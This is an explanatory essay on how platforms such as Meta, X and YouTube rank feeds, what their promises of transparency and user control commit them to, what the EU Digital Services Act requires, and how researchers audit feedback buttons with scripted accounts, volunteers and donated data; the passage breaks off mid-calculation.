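# Transparency and user control in platform AI: what companies promise and how the promises are tested

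## How platforms choose what people see, and what transparency and control can mean

The companies behind large online platforms name transparency and user control as principles for governing their AI. Meta, for example, makes "transparency and control" one of the five pillars of its work on responsible AI. Transparency means that people can find out how an AI system affects what they see. User control means that they can change what it shows them or which data about them it uses. On Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, the AI is mostly a recommender system, the set of models that selects and orders the content a user sees. Advertising systems, chatbots and labels on AI-made images raise the same issues, but this section starts with the feed because most of the controls companies offer act on it.

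### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

A large platform holds far more material than anyone could scroll through, so a recommender system narrows it down in stages. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, describes a design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Fast, rough algorithms then search a stock of possibly billions of items for a few hundred to a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment. A more precise model scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring items go into the feed. Many systems then compare those items with one another and rearrange them so that the user doesn't get ten posts in a row on one subject.

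The scoring step matters most for everything that follows. The model does not measure how good a post is. It estimates, for one user and one post, how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X, in the description it published with its code in May 2026, lists fifteen of them, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering on the post, pressing "Not interested" and reporting it. The list in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (a system card, meaning a page in which a company describes how one of its AI systems works) includes how long the person will look at a post and whether they will take a screenshot. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

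score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of action)

Actions the company wants to encourage have positive weights, and signs of annoyance have negative ones. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts a model learns from data, while the weights are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth.

Companies seldom publish those weights. Twitter (now X) did so in 2023, and X released a new set on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* on a Russian security news site, reported that a like counted 0.5, a reply 5, "Not interested" −43.2 and a report −234. Some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, and X corrected them the next day. The weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received.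 That chance is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so without a huge weight it would have little effect on the ranking.

The weights also change. The reply weight was 13.5 in 2023. Mick, a user who reads each code release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 the weight for "Not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight of a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the button had become slightly weaker relative to a like, with the ratio falling from about 86 to one in August to about 79 to one.

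### How watch time can outweigh a button

An invented example shows how the formula handles a user's complaint. Ana has watched many poker videos to the end, but she is tired of them and presses "Not interested" under the latest one. The next time she opens the app, the system chooses between a new poker video and a gardening video for the top of her feed. Suppose the company gives watching to the end a weight of +10, a like +1 and "Not interested" −40.

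| Candidate | Chance she watches to the end | Chance she likes it | Chance she presses "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker video, before her press | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6.00 + 0.05 − 0.40 = 5.65 |
| Poker video, after her press | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.00 + 0.05 − 2.00 = 4.05 |
| Gardening video | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.00 + 0.10 − 0.40 = 2.70 |

Ana's press made the model's estimate of another press five times as high and lowered the poker video's score by more than a quarter. The poker video still comes first because her many hours of watching outweigh one press. (The example holds the model's estimate of her watching fixed, though a real system might lower that too.) Gardening would come first if the estimated chance of another press rose above about 8.4 percent, or if the company doubled the weight to −80, which would put gardening ahead by 2.30 to 2.05. Ana sees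 the same button with either weight, and her screen doesn't show which one the company chose.

When a ranking score is a sum of signals, a strong signal of one kind can make up for a weak or hostile signal of another, a property Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. To study its effect on misinformation, they rebuilt X's 2023 ranking on posts from the 2024 US election and simulated how posts would spread, since they had no access to X's internal logs. Posts linking to unreliable sources drew a larger share of quick reactions and fewer replies, and the quick reactions made up for the missing replies in the sum. Changing the weights rarely helped, and 74.3 percent of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried widened the gap they wanted to close. A rule that scaled down a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations did narrow the gap.

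User controls that look alike can differ greatly in force, depending on where they act. Some are rules applied before scoring. X drops posts from blocked and muted accounts, and posts containing words the user has muted, before it scores any posts, so no amount of predicted watch time can bring them back. "Not interested" is instead one more probability in the sum that produces a post's score.

### Explicit and implicit signals

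The model learns its probabilities from what people have done before. This includes explicit signals, where people deliberately state a preference by, for example, pressing "Like" or "Not interested". It also includes implicit signals, where the system infers a preference from behaviour, such as how long someone watches a video or pauses over a post while scrolling.

Implicit signals are plentiful because everyone who uses the app produces them without trying, but they are ambiguous. Stray and colleagues give the example of dwell time, the time a person spends on an item. If older users read more slowly, a system that equates time with satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. Dwell time also depends on whether the item was the first one the person clicked in a list. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis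 of the 2023 release, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan worried that a system that rewards dwell time will promote things people stare at but would never choose to share or endorse. He was pleased that Twitter's formula appeared to leave dwell time out, but X's 2026 list includes it.

Some actions are hard to classify. A reply is deliberate, but it is addressed to the post's author, not the ranking system, and X's formula has a single term for all replies, friendly or furious. Surveys come closer to capturing a considered opinion. YouTube, for example, asks some users to rate videos it recommended to them. But platforms can survey only a small fraction of users, so they often train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

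In Ana's case, the two kinds of signal conflict. A company could defend the outcome by saying that her viewing shows what she really enjoys. She could answer that she pressed the button to overrule her viewing habits. The formula cannot be used to settle who is right, because it only applies the relative weight the company has given to a press and a minute of watching. Any claim that the button gives her control depends on that weight.

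### What companies can mean by transparency

"We are transparent about our AI" can be a claim about three quite different disclosures.

The least demanding form of transparency is a notice that AI is in use, such as a sentence telling Ana that an AI system orders her feed, or a label on a synthetic image. A general description of the system goes further, and might tell her that the ranking depends on what people watch, like and share. An explanation of one decision is more specific. It might tell her that she is seeing this poker video because she watched four others this week. Only this explanation is about her, and it is the only one she could compare with her memory of what she did.

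A general description of a system, however long, does not explain an individual decision. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had made public by its 2025 update. It started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the component that produced it. At 13 points it could trace no further, because the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X's August 2026 release filled some of these gaps by including ranking weights and filtering code, but it could not fill them all. As Narayanan argued about the 2023 release, the code does not directly specify how to rank posts. Models learn that from records of what users did, and a platform cannot publish those models or records without violating its users'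 privacy. Someone could therefore read all the released code, learn that a predicted reply is worth five points, and still not know why a particular post reached Ana.

Another weakness of system cards is that readers have no way to find out whether a system uses a signal that its card omits. Meta lists five signals for predicting whether a user will click the "X" on a post, and all five are counts of posts the person has recently viewed. The list doesn't include past clicks on the "X", although the card does list past uses of "Show more" as a signal for predicting clicks on that button. Facebook's system may treat the two buttons differently, but Meta introduces each list with the word "include", so the list for the "X" may just be incomplete.

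Who receives an explanation also matters. When X released its ranking code in August 2026, it began testing a tool that shows people the labels on their own accounts and posts that might limit how widely those posts travel. In *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, Hutchinson (2026) reports the company's aim that users should be able to check whether X is holding back their posts, judge the system's fairness, and learn "why they see particular content". The tool helps with the first aim, but because it shows people only their own labels, it doesn't tell them why a stranger's post appeared in their feed.

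### What companies can mean by control

Control covers a similarly wide range. Often the user corrects a result by pressing "Hide", "Show less" or "Not interested" after seeing something unwanted. Meta writes in its card that "Show less" "temporarily" lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it, but gives no duration. A user can also state a preference in advance by choosing topics or muting words, which should affect posts she hasn't seen yet. Or she can switch personalisation off. The platform then promises nothing about any topic, only that her history will stop influencing the selection, so two people with opposite tastes who choose the same option should get much the same results. For recommended posts on Facebook, Meta's card directs people who want this to a search box in the Feeds tab, where the results depend on the words they type.

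Stray and colleagues set a high standard for user control. Users must be able to select the content they see and the type and degree of personalisation, and to understand the processes behind it. They also warn that, with any such feature, feeling in control is different from being in control. Placebo controls, which do nothing, can make users more satisfied, and people can fail to notice even large effects of controls that work. High satisfaction with a company's settings therefore shows only that people like having them, and a user who complains that a button is useless may be mistaken.

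More control is not always better. Stray and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for dieting videos and whom the system could identify as having an eating disorder. If research indicates that such videos harm people with eating disorders, the platform has a reason to refuse the request. When a control doesn't do what the user asked, the cause might therefore be a safety decision rather than a malfunction, and an outside observer would need to know the platform's policy to tell which.

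### What EU law requires

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets legal duties for online platforms and stricter ones for very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 27 requires online platforms generally, not only the very large ones, to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. The law firm Freshfields notes that this includes the relative importance of parameters such as watch history or location. Since this information goes into the terms and conditions, it is a general description, and Article 27 does not oblige a platform to tell a user why it showed them a particular video.

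The other three provisions apply to the very large platforms. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that works without profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests or traits. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of whether they meet their obligations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditors' reports go to the European Commission and can lead to enforcement. Under Article 40, regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works, and researchers who pass a vetting procedure can get non-public data to study risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer observe that Article 40 neither mentions access to source code nor rules it out.

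A platform can meet the letter of Article 27 with a well-written page, and it can add a switch to its settings menu within a week. Someone still has to check whether the page describes the system that is running and whether the switch changes the feed. One way to check is an algorithm audit, in which researchers give a system chosen inputs and record its outputs. When a company says that its users have transparency and control, what observations would show that the claim is true or false?

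## What the companies promise

On 22 June 2021, four months before it renamed itself Meta, Facebook announced that it had organised its work on responsible AI around "five pillars" (Facebook, 2021). One was transparency and control, and the others were privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, and accountability and governance.

### Facebook's transparency and control pillar

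Under this pillar, Facebook said people should have more transparency about, and control over, how it collects and uses information about them. It also said it was "striving" to be more open about when and how its AI systems make decisions that affect users, to make these decisions easier to explain, and to tell people which controls they have over those decisions.

Read literally, that last clause commits Facebook to telling users about their controls, but not to providing any. Facebook's examples went further. They included "Why am I seeing this?" tools for posts and advertisements, settings for the data behind the feed (including records of what people do outside Facebook), and a way to pick favourite friends and Pages that should influence the ranking. Users could also turn off AI-driven personalisation of the News Feed "altogether". Facebook would publish important ranking signals and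 significant changes to the algorithms on a new website, the Transparency Center. It also looked forward to discussing its models with outside experts and regulators, as long as this protected privacy and revealed no trade secrets.

Facebook wrote that two sets of principles had heavily influenced the pillars: the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, by an expert group advising the European Commission, and the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. Facebook had helped to develop the OECD principles. Both sets date from 2019, and neither is legally binding. They ask for transparency but don't put it under the same heading as user control. The EU guidelines have a separate requirement for "human agency and oversight", and the OECD pairs transparency with explainability.

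Because Facebook pairs transparency with user control, it can easily answer questions about one by pointing to progress on the other. Ana, the viewer who is tired of poker videos, might get a notice explaining why she was shown another one but still be unable to stop them, or she might get a button that removes them and never learn why they appeared.

Only one item in the pillar had a deadline. Instagram staff were writing model cards, standard documents that each describe one AI model, and aimed to cover every Instagram model before the end of 2022. Eleven days after that deadline, Meta (2023) published a progress report on responsible AI. It described model cards for some of the company's research models and a prototype card for whole systems, but did not mention the Instagram goal. Meta may well have reached the goal, but outsiders could not check because the Instagram cards were internal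 documents.

### What became of the pillar

Meta made a larger set of promises on 29 June 2023, when it released a batch of policies and explainers about AI in its products. *Meta to AI skeptics* (Axios, 2023) described the release as an early attempt to address worries about AI by a company that had sometimes been slow to act on privacy and misinformation. In the main statement, *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, rejected as a myth the idea that algorithms leave people powerless over what they see, and promised them more insight into it and more control over it.

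Some of his announcements were specific. Meta published 22 system cards and extended its explanation notices to Reels, its short videos. It also listed categories of signals that, according to Clegg, made up the "vast majority" of those used to rank posts from a person's own network on Facebook. Users could switch from an algorithmically ranked feed to a chronological one. Clegg also added a third limit to the two Facebook had set in 2021, saying that Meta would withhold signals that might help people evade its defences against harmful content.

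Meta has since split up the Responsible AI team, which Facebook introduced in the 2021 announcement and which was supposed to do much of this work. In a response to the UK's AI Safety Summit dated 20 October 2023, Meta (2023) wrote that it continued to invest in the team and that the five pillars had been core to its AI development for years. News of the split broke about a month later. Most of what is public about it comes from press reports that Ross Kelly gathered in ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*. Some members moved to the generative AI product team and others to AI infrastructure, which a spokesperson said would bring them closer to the development of core products. Kelly accepted that this made some sense, since people inside a product team can raise concerns while they build the product, but accused Meta of disregarding its own pillars. The team had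 reportedly had little autonomy even before the split, and an earlier restructuring had left it a "shell".

The break-up is weak evidence of whether the features work. Meta still offered Favourites and the chronological feed in 2026. The break-up matters more for the unfinished part of the pillar. In 2021 the team was developing a standard way to document Facebook's models, and the company hoped eventually to feed that documentation automatically into the explanations and controls that users see. After November 2023 the people responsible for this work were spread across several departments.

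Meta kept using the pillars' names. In March 2024 Meta (2024) told a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales that the five pillars guided its work and that it had based them on principles from the EU and the OECD. That September, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for developers who build on its Llama language models, still described transparency and control as core to the company's approach. As of March 2026 Meta's "About AI" page listed all five pillars as the organisation's "core principles", but gave only their names. To find out what "Transparency & Control" commits Meta to, a reader would have to go back to the older texts.

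The section on responsible AI in Meta's *Human rights report* (2026), which covers 2025, doesn't name the pillars either. Much of the section describes the company's Frontier AI Framework, a procedure for judging whether advanced models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make chemical or biological weapons. Those risks are serious, but they have little to do with whether Ana can remove poker from her feed.

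Meta's current promises to users are on another page, *User Control*, updated on 2 March 2026. There the company tells people that it wants them "to be in charge" of the types of content they see. It lists 21 controls for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, from "Not interested" and a list of hidden words to blocking, sleep mode and appeals. One of them, "Your Algorithm", lets users name topics they want more or less of. Meta adds that the available controls vary by region and device. The page doesn't mention the pillars, but it is far more specific than they were, and most of the promises that outsiders can check come from it.

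The promises on that page cover what a user can set, but they leave the company free to change the defaults. For example, Meta says its political content control lets people decide whether its apps recommend political content to them. Meta also says that in 2025 it ended its earlier effort to show people less civic content and began recommending more political posts based on personal signals such as likes. Someone who had never opened the setting could therefore have seen more political posts without Meta breaking its promise about the control.

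### Principles that separate the two, limit them or leave them out

Meta's own statements of principles differ on transparency and control. Of the 2021 pillar's promises, the core values on Meta's *Responsible AI* page in April 2024 included only the one about data. It said people should have more transparency and control around how Meta collects and uses data about them. The goal of openness about AI decisions was no longer among the core values. Further down the page, Meta wrote that it wanted people to be able to manage their experience without necessarily relying on AI ranking, so control over the feed remained a stated aim, though not a core value.

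Control over data can give users some control over content. If Ana could delete her viewing history, the recommender system would lose its main reason for showing her poker, and her feed would probably change. But a company could keep its promise about data without giving her control over content. It could show her all the data it holds on her and let her switch off tracking on other websites, yet still rank her feed by what she watches in the app and keep showing her poker videos.

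Google, which owns YouTube, once made a similarly limited promise. In an earlier version of its *AI Principles*, the company promised "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data" under the heading of privacy. Under accountability, it promised opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations and appeal, and added that its AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control". Control by Google's own engineers would satisfy that last promise, even if users had no settings to change. The word "appropriate" also lets Google decide how much transparency and control is enough.

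As of August 2026, Google's *Our AI Principles* no longer mentions transparency or user control under any of its three headings, which are bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The closest commitment is to human oversight and "feedback mechanisms to align with user goals". Google's products still have controls, such as YouTube's "Not interested" button, and the DSA's duties apply whatever a company puts in its principles. But a critic who finds the button useless can't accuse Google of breaking one of its AI principles.

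Meta has separate principles for transparency and control in its devices, mainly AI glasses and virtual reality headsets. In its *Innovative by nature. Responsible by design*, the principle "Never surprise people" requires the company to be open about how a product works and what data it collects. Under another principle, "Provide controls that matter", Meta admits that it "won't offer controls for everything". Where there is no control, people should at least know enough to decide whether to use the product.

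That standard is modest but clear. It makes leaving the product the user's last means of control. This works tolerably for a pair of glasses that someone hasn't bought yet, but few people would give up Facebook, where their friends and photographs already are, over a button that does too little.

Meta also uses the term "pillars" for commitments unrelated to AI transparency or user control. The web page for its *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* (2025) lists four "strategic pillars", including one to "operate transparently and sustainably". Transparency there means reporting on the company's own conduct, so this set of pillars is not evidence that Meta promises user control.

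In August 2026, X began testing a label tool with the stated aim that users should learn why they see particular content. X thereby promises transparency but not control. The tool falls short of that promise because it covers only a user's own account and posts.

### Wording that no observation can contradict

"Striving" describes an effort, so the sentence would have been true even if Facebook had completely failed to make its AI more transparent, as long as someone there was trying. Only evidence about the effort itself, such as staff, budgets and abandoned projects, could count against it. This is why the break-up of the Responsible AI team attracted so much attention. But even the break-up didn't prove that Meta had stopped trying, because the company could reply that the same people were still doing the work in other departments.

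The promise of "more control" has a different weakness. It has no fixed baseline, so a company can keep it by adding one button to its app, even if the button does nothing. The number of controls also doesn't show how much they do. Two of the 21 entries on Meta's list let people limit their time in the apps, which may be useful but doesn't change which posts they see.

The promises about explanations are also hedged. Clegg wrote that a user could click on a reel to learn how her previous activity "may have informed" the models behind it. Suppose a notice tells Ana that she is seeing a video because she liked a poker clip last week. If that like didn't affect the ranking, the notice is misleading, but it is still consistent with Clegg's promise because he wrote only "may have".

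Meta has described the same feedback buttons in several ways. In January 2023 it wrote that "Show more" and "Show less" let people "directly influence" their recommendations. That June, Clegg told users that they could see more of what they want and less of what they don't. On the same day, Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023) said more narrowly that pressing "Show less" on Facebook or "Not interested" on Instagram would "temporarily decrease the ranking score" of similar content.

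Meta's statement is the most precise of the three and also the weakest. Someone who presses "Not interested" probably expects the topic to disappear, or at least appear less often. Meta promised only that a score inside its system would drop temporarily. In the invented example of Ana's feed, one press lowered the poker video's score but left the video at the top. If the effect later wore off, Meta's statement would still have been true, even though Ana never saw a change.

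Also, only the company can see the score, so researchers can record which posts appear and in what order, but they can't check whether a score fell. If they find no change in the feed, Meta can answer that the score fell too little to affect it, and if the topic comes back after a month, Meta can answer that it only promised to lower the score "temporarily".

Even the meaning of "similar" is uncertain. In Meta's own example, a person who clicks "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible might want fewer posts by the cousin or fewer posts about cars. The system has to predict which, and Meta expected its predictions to improve as more people used the feature. A test that counted only car posts could therefore conclude that the button had failed when the system had instead shown fewer of the cousin's posts.

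By 2026 the wording for "Not interested" had become even weaker. Meta now writes that the button "informs our recommendation systems, which take into account that feedback". It doesn't state there whether the feedback will lead to fewer such posts, or how many fewer. Meta promises more for the "X" on Facebook posts. Clicking it hides the post and "will train our systems to deliver fewer posts like it". People use both buttons to express dislike, and would have little reason to suspect that the promises differ.

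Meta has some reason to word its promises cautiously. Its models and signals change often, and a figure that was right in March could be wrong by May. Facebook also acknowledged in 2021 that the predictions of complex AI systems are hard to explain and that the work was in its infancy, so "striving" was probably an honest description of its progress on explanations.

This defence is much less convincing for feedback buttons, because Meta runs the system and can compare people who press "Not interested" with similar people who don't. Meta does publish measurements for another kind of transparency. It reports that, between early 2024 and early 2025, the rate at which it notified users about eligible enforcement of its content rules rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. The same report has no figure for how much a feedback button reduces unwanted posts.

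### Promises that an observation could contradict

Other promises are specific enough to be proven false. If two people follow the same accounts but have opposite viewing habits, for example, they should see the same feed after they "turn off personalisation". The 2021 wording, "turn off", suggests a setting that stays off, whereas in 2023 Clegg described a separate tab or view that users go to. Facebook didn't say whether the choice lasts until the next time someone opens the app.

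Some of these promises take much less evidence to refute than others. If a user adds "steak" to her hidden words and a suggested post with "steak" in its caption appears anyway, that one post shows that the feature failed. Testing a promise of "fewer" posts requires a comparison. Suppose poker fell from 20 to 15 of every 100 videos in Ana's feed after she pressed the button. If a big tournament had just ended and poker fell by the same amount for a similar viewer who pressed nothing, the drop in Ana's feed doesn't show that the button worked.

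The table below lists what would count against each promise. The 2021 promises come from Facebook, the 2023 promises from Clegg, and the 2026 promises from Meta's page on user control. "Matched accounts" have the same history and settings except for the control being tested.

| Promise | Feature | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company is striving to be more transparent about AI decisions (2021) | Several, including explanation notices and the Transparency Center | Nothing visible in the feed; only evidence that the company had stopped trying |
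| Users can turn off AI-driven personalisation of the feed (2021) | A feed without personalised ranking | Two accounts follow the same people but have opposite viewing histories, and they get different posts or a different order |
| Users can see how their past activity may have led to a recommendation (2023) | "Why am I seeing this?" | The notice names activity that never took place on the account |
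| The published categories cover the vast majority of signals used to rank posts from a user's own network (2023) | Signal lists in the Transparency Center | Company records show many signals outside those categories, which only someone with inside access could establish |
| Users can see less of the content they don't want (2023) | "Show less" and "Not interested" | Accounts that press the button go on seeing as many similar posts as matched accounts that don't |
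| Clicking the "X" leads to fewer similar posts in future (2026) | The "X" on Facebook posts | Similar posts become no rarer than on matched accounts, or soon return to their old level |
| Users can hide suggested posts that contain words they choose (2026) | Hidden Words | One suggested post appears with a listed word in its caption or hashtags |
| Users can stop suggested posts for 30 days (2026) | Snooze | A suggested post appears in the feed before the 30 days are over |
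| Users can see the newest posts first, from accounts they follow (2026) | Reverse-chronological feed | An older post appears above a newer one, or a post that isn't an advertisement comes from an account the user doesn't follow |
| Users can decide whether the apps recommend political content (2026) | Political content control | Accounts that opt out get as many political recommendations as matched accounts that don't |

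## How researchers test a claim from outside

The promise "See less of what you don't want" is too vague to test. Researchers first have to decide whose feed to examine, what counts as unwanted, how often the user complains and how long to wait for a result. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, advise auditors to break a broad risk down into a scenario that names the person affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved. Researchers can treat a promise the same way. For example, they could restate "Users control their feed" as a claim about two accounts with the same history of watching a lot of poker videos. If one account then presses "Not interested" on every poker video and the other presses nothing, the first will get fewer poker videos in its next 200 videos than the second.

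Researchers can test a platform's claim about its feed using accounts run by software or real people. Software can repeat the same behaviour exactly, but it may behave quite unlike a real user. Real people behave naturally, but they do many things at once, so it is hard to tell what changed their feeds.

### Accounts run by software

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested YouTube's buttons with sock-puppet accounts, which follow a script. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, for up to 30 minutes each, so that the topic spread across its homepage. It then repeated a single action 40 times, such as clicking "Not interested" on a recommended video or deleting a watched video from its history. The software recorded the top ten homepage recommendations before the viewing, after it, and after the 40 actions.

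Some accounts served as controls and only refreshed the homepage during the last stage. In these accounts, the topic's share of recommendations rose for all four topics the team tested, in one case from 20 to 34 percent, although the rises were not statistically significant. The team needed the control accounts to separate a button's effect from changes in the feed that would have happened anyway.

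To keep other differences small, the team also ran all 35 accounts for a topic at the same time and from the same region, and gave each button the same five starting lists of videos. Scripted accounts allow this control, so if those that press a button end up with consistently different feeds, the button is the likely cause.

Chance still has a large effect on audit results. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two new TikTok accounts that did exactly the same things, yet the videos in one feed shared on average only 10 percent of their hashtags with those in the other. A single pair of accounts is therefore weak evidence. Even Liu and colleagues used only five accounts for each button and topic, with ten homepage recommendations from each, so one video changed a result by two percentage points.

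Researchers can reduce the noise by starting from accounts with identical histories. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, recorded the viewing history of a TikTok account and submitted it for new accounts that hadn't watched anything. To check that this worked, they compared the next 200 videos in line for the original account, four copies and three accounts with no history. The original had watched cooking videos, and the copies' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's and far more than the feeds of the accounts with no history. Researchers can then press "Not interested" on one copy, skip the same kind of video on another, and see how the feeds diverge. The technique copies only what an account watched in its main feed, so it misses any interest shown by searching.

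Scripted viewing histories are artificial, so Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used the real histories of American desktop users in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. For each of 125 histories, four accounts watched the same 60 videos as the real person. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top video in the sidebar. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had, and the gap was widest for heavy viewers of far-right channels. Without the account that followed the person's own choices, an audit might have found partisan recommendations in these feeds and blamed YouTube for them.

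Language models have made the scripts less crude. Older scripts often just looked for certain hashtags. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts for 10 to 16 days. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide, from each video's description and audio transcript, whether the video suited the account's assigned interests and opinions. If it did, the account watched, liked and bookmarked it. But unlike most people, these accounts skipped everything outside their assigned interests.

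Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. Real users like, share and comment, have several interests, and may not complain about every unwanted video. They may also find something new to watch, which would push the old topic out of the feed. The team therefore does not claim that real users will see effects of the same size.

If a feed doesn't change after a scripted account presses a button, the platform may have ignored the press, but it may also never have registered it, which is easy to miss. After their audit, Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the accounts' data, as EU data protection law allows. The viewing histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

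This complicates a finding by Mosnar and colleagues, who repeated two earlier TikTok audits. Those audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in early 2025 watching had the strongest influence. TikTok may have changed its system in the three and a half years since the older audit, but the missing follows might also explain the result.

### Experiments with volunteers

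A browser extension is a small program that can record or change the web pages a person sees. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, used one to add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes how the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a different type of feedback in each: a dislike, a request to remove the video from the person's history, "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". In the fifth, the button was a placebo that sent nothing, and the sixth had no extra button.

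Mozilla's experiment needed a placebo group because people who complain about a video differ from people who don't, and their feeds probably differ too. The placebo group also saw something they disliked and pressed a button, but their button sent no complaint to YouTube. Their later recommendations therefore indicate what the other participants would have received if YouTube had never got their complaints.

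Mozilla analysed data from 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of them, about 27 percent, rejected at least one video, so the evidence on the buttons comes from that smaller group. Liu and colleagues point to other weaknesses. Volunteers could reject videos on any topic, so the study could not show how well a button works against a particular one. They might keep watching videos like those they had rejected. They could also use YouTube's own buttons, even in the placebo group, which would reduce unwanted videos there too and make the buttons look less effective than they are.

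Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't make them typical of all users. People who install a tool to investigate YouTube's recommendations are probably more annoyed by them than most users are. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited through market research firms instead, but 62 percent of their American sample were Democrats or leaned that way, and 43 percent had a college degree. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 qualified for the analysis by keeping it for at least a week and completing a survey. The opening survey drew 16,823 responses and the last one 3,739. The team found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed, but it could compare them only on traits it had measured.

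For six months, their extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X using one of five alternative ranking methods. Experiments on feeds used to depend largely on the platforms. *Outer Limits* (2026), a paper on changing what people see on Reddit, cites a study in which Meta altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users. With an extension, outsiders can compare a company's feed with one that the company doesn't offer. However, they can do this only in desktop browsers, and according to Kaplan and colleagues, around two thirds of TikTok traffic comes from mobile devices.

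### Records that users donate

Researchers can also study what people have already done. In a data donation, volunteers ask a platform for its records about them and give them to the researchers. The records can cover months of ordinary use, including on a phone, without interference from the researchers.

Records donated by users are useful for checking whether scripted accounts behave like real people. Mosnar and colleagues cite a study of donated TikTok histories which found that people did not watch most videos to the end. In their own audit, the standard account watched every video in full, or for two minutes if the video was longer than that.

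The records are much weaker evidence of what caused a change. Suppose Ana's records show that poker videos became rarer after she pressed "Not interested". She probably pressed the button because she was tired of poker, so she may have started skipping poker videos on the same day, and the skipping could explain the drop. Comparing her with users who never pressed the button wouldn't show whether the button caused the drop, since those users may never have tired of poker.

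Viewing records can also leave out what a person rejected. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that a record of the YouTube videos people clicked on doesn't show which others the site offered them. A fall in poker viewing might mean that YouTube recommended less poker, or that it recommended just as much and Ana watched less of it.

### What users know and understand

Even if a button works in tests with scripted accounts, it doesn't help users who don't know about it. Liu and colleagues showed screenshots of the buttons to 300 American adults who had used YouTube and surveyed them. They excluded people who failed any of three attention checks and weighted the remaining answers by age and gender. They estimated that 44 percent of adult users in the United States did not know that the "Not interested" button existed.

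Surveys measure awareness well, but they are poor at measuring whether a control works because a user can't compare her feed with the one she would have had without pressing the button. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants about whether they felt in control of their recommendations. That question required people's own answers, though people can be wrong about how much control they have.

Usability tests examine whether people can operate a feature. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Active Online Choices* (2021) tested different designs for privacy and other settings, measuring how accurately people completed tasks, whether they understood the consequences of their choices and whether they felt in control. It makes sense to measure these separately because someone might find the right switch and feel in control while misunderstanding what it does.

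Experts can also inspect a design without recruiting users. Simply Secure, a group that worked with Mozilla, mapped YouTube's controls and found that people could mostly react to bad recommendations but do little to prevent them. According to Mozilla, it also found that some of the pages YouTube sent people to, such as Settings, did nothing. An inspection like this can reveal a missing or misleading option, but not how strongly a working button changes the feed.

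### What published code can add

Published code helps a researcher decide what result to expect. On X, muting a word filters out posts that contain it, whereas pressing "Not interested" only changes a score. Even one post with a muted word would therefore be a fault, but the researcher could not call it a fault if one similar post appeared after the user pressed "Not interested".

A reader can't tell from the code alone how large a button's effect is, or whether the company is running the published version. Researchers can use accounts to test whether X behaves as the published code would. If posts with muted words kept appearing, the filter might have a bug, or X might be running different code. If none appeared, the result would fit the published code but wouldn't prove that the rest of the release was accurate.

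### From counts to a verdict

Researchers usually test a control by counting unwanted items. In a hypothetical test, two groups of accounts have the same poker-filled history, but only one group uses the control. Each group sees 400 videos. The group without the control gets 60 poker videos, so the prevalence of poker, a common measure, is 60/400, or 15 percent. The group with the control gets 36, or 9 percent.

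The relative reduction compares the two rates:

relative reduction = 1 − (treated rate / baseline rate) = 1 − (0.09 / 0.15) = 0.40

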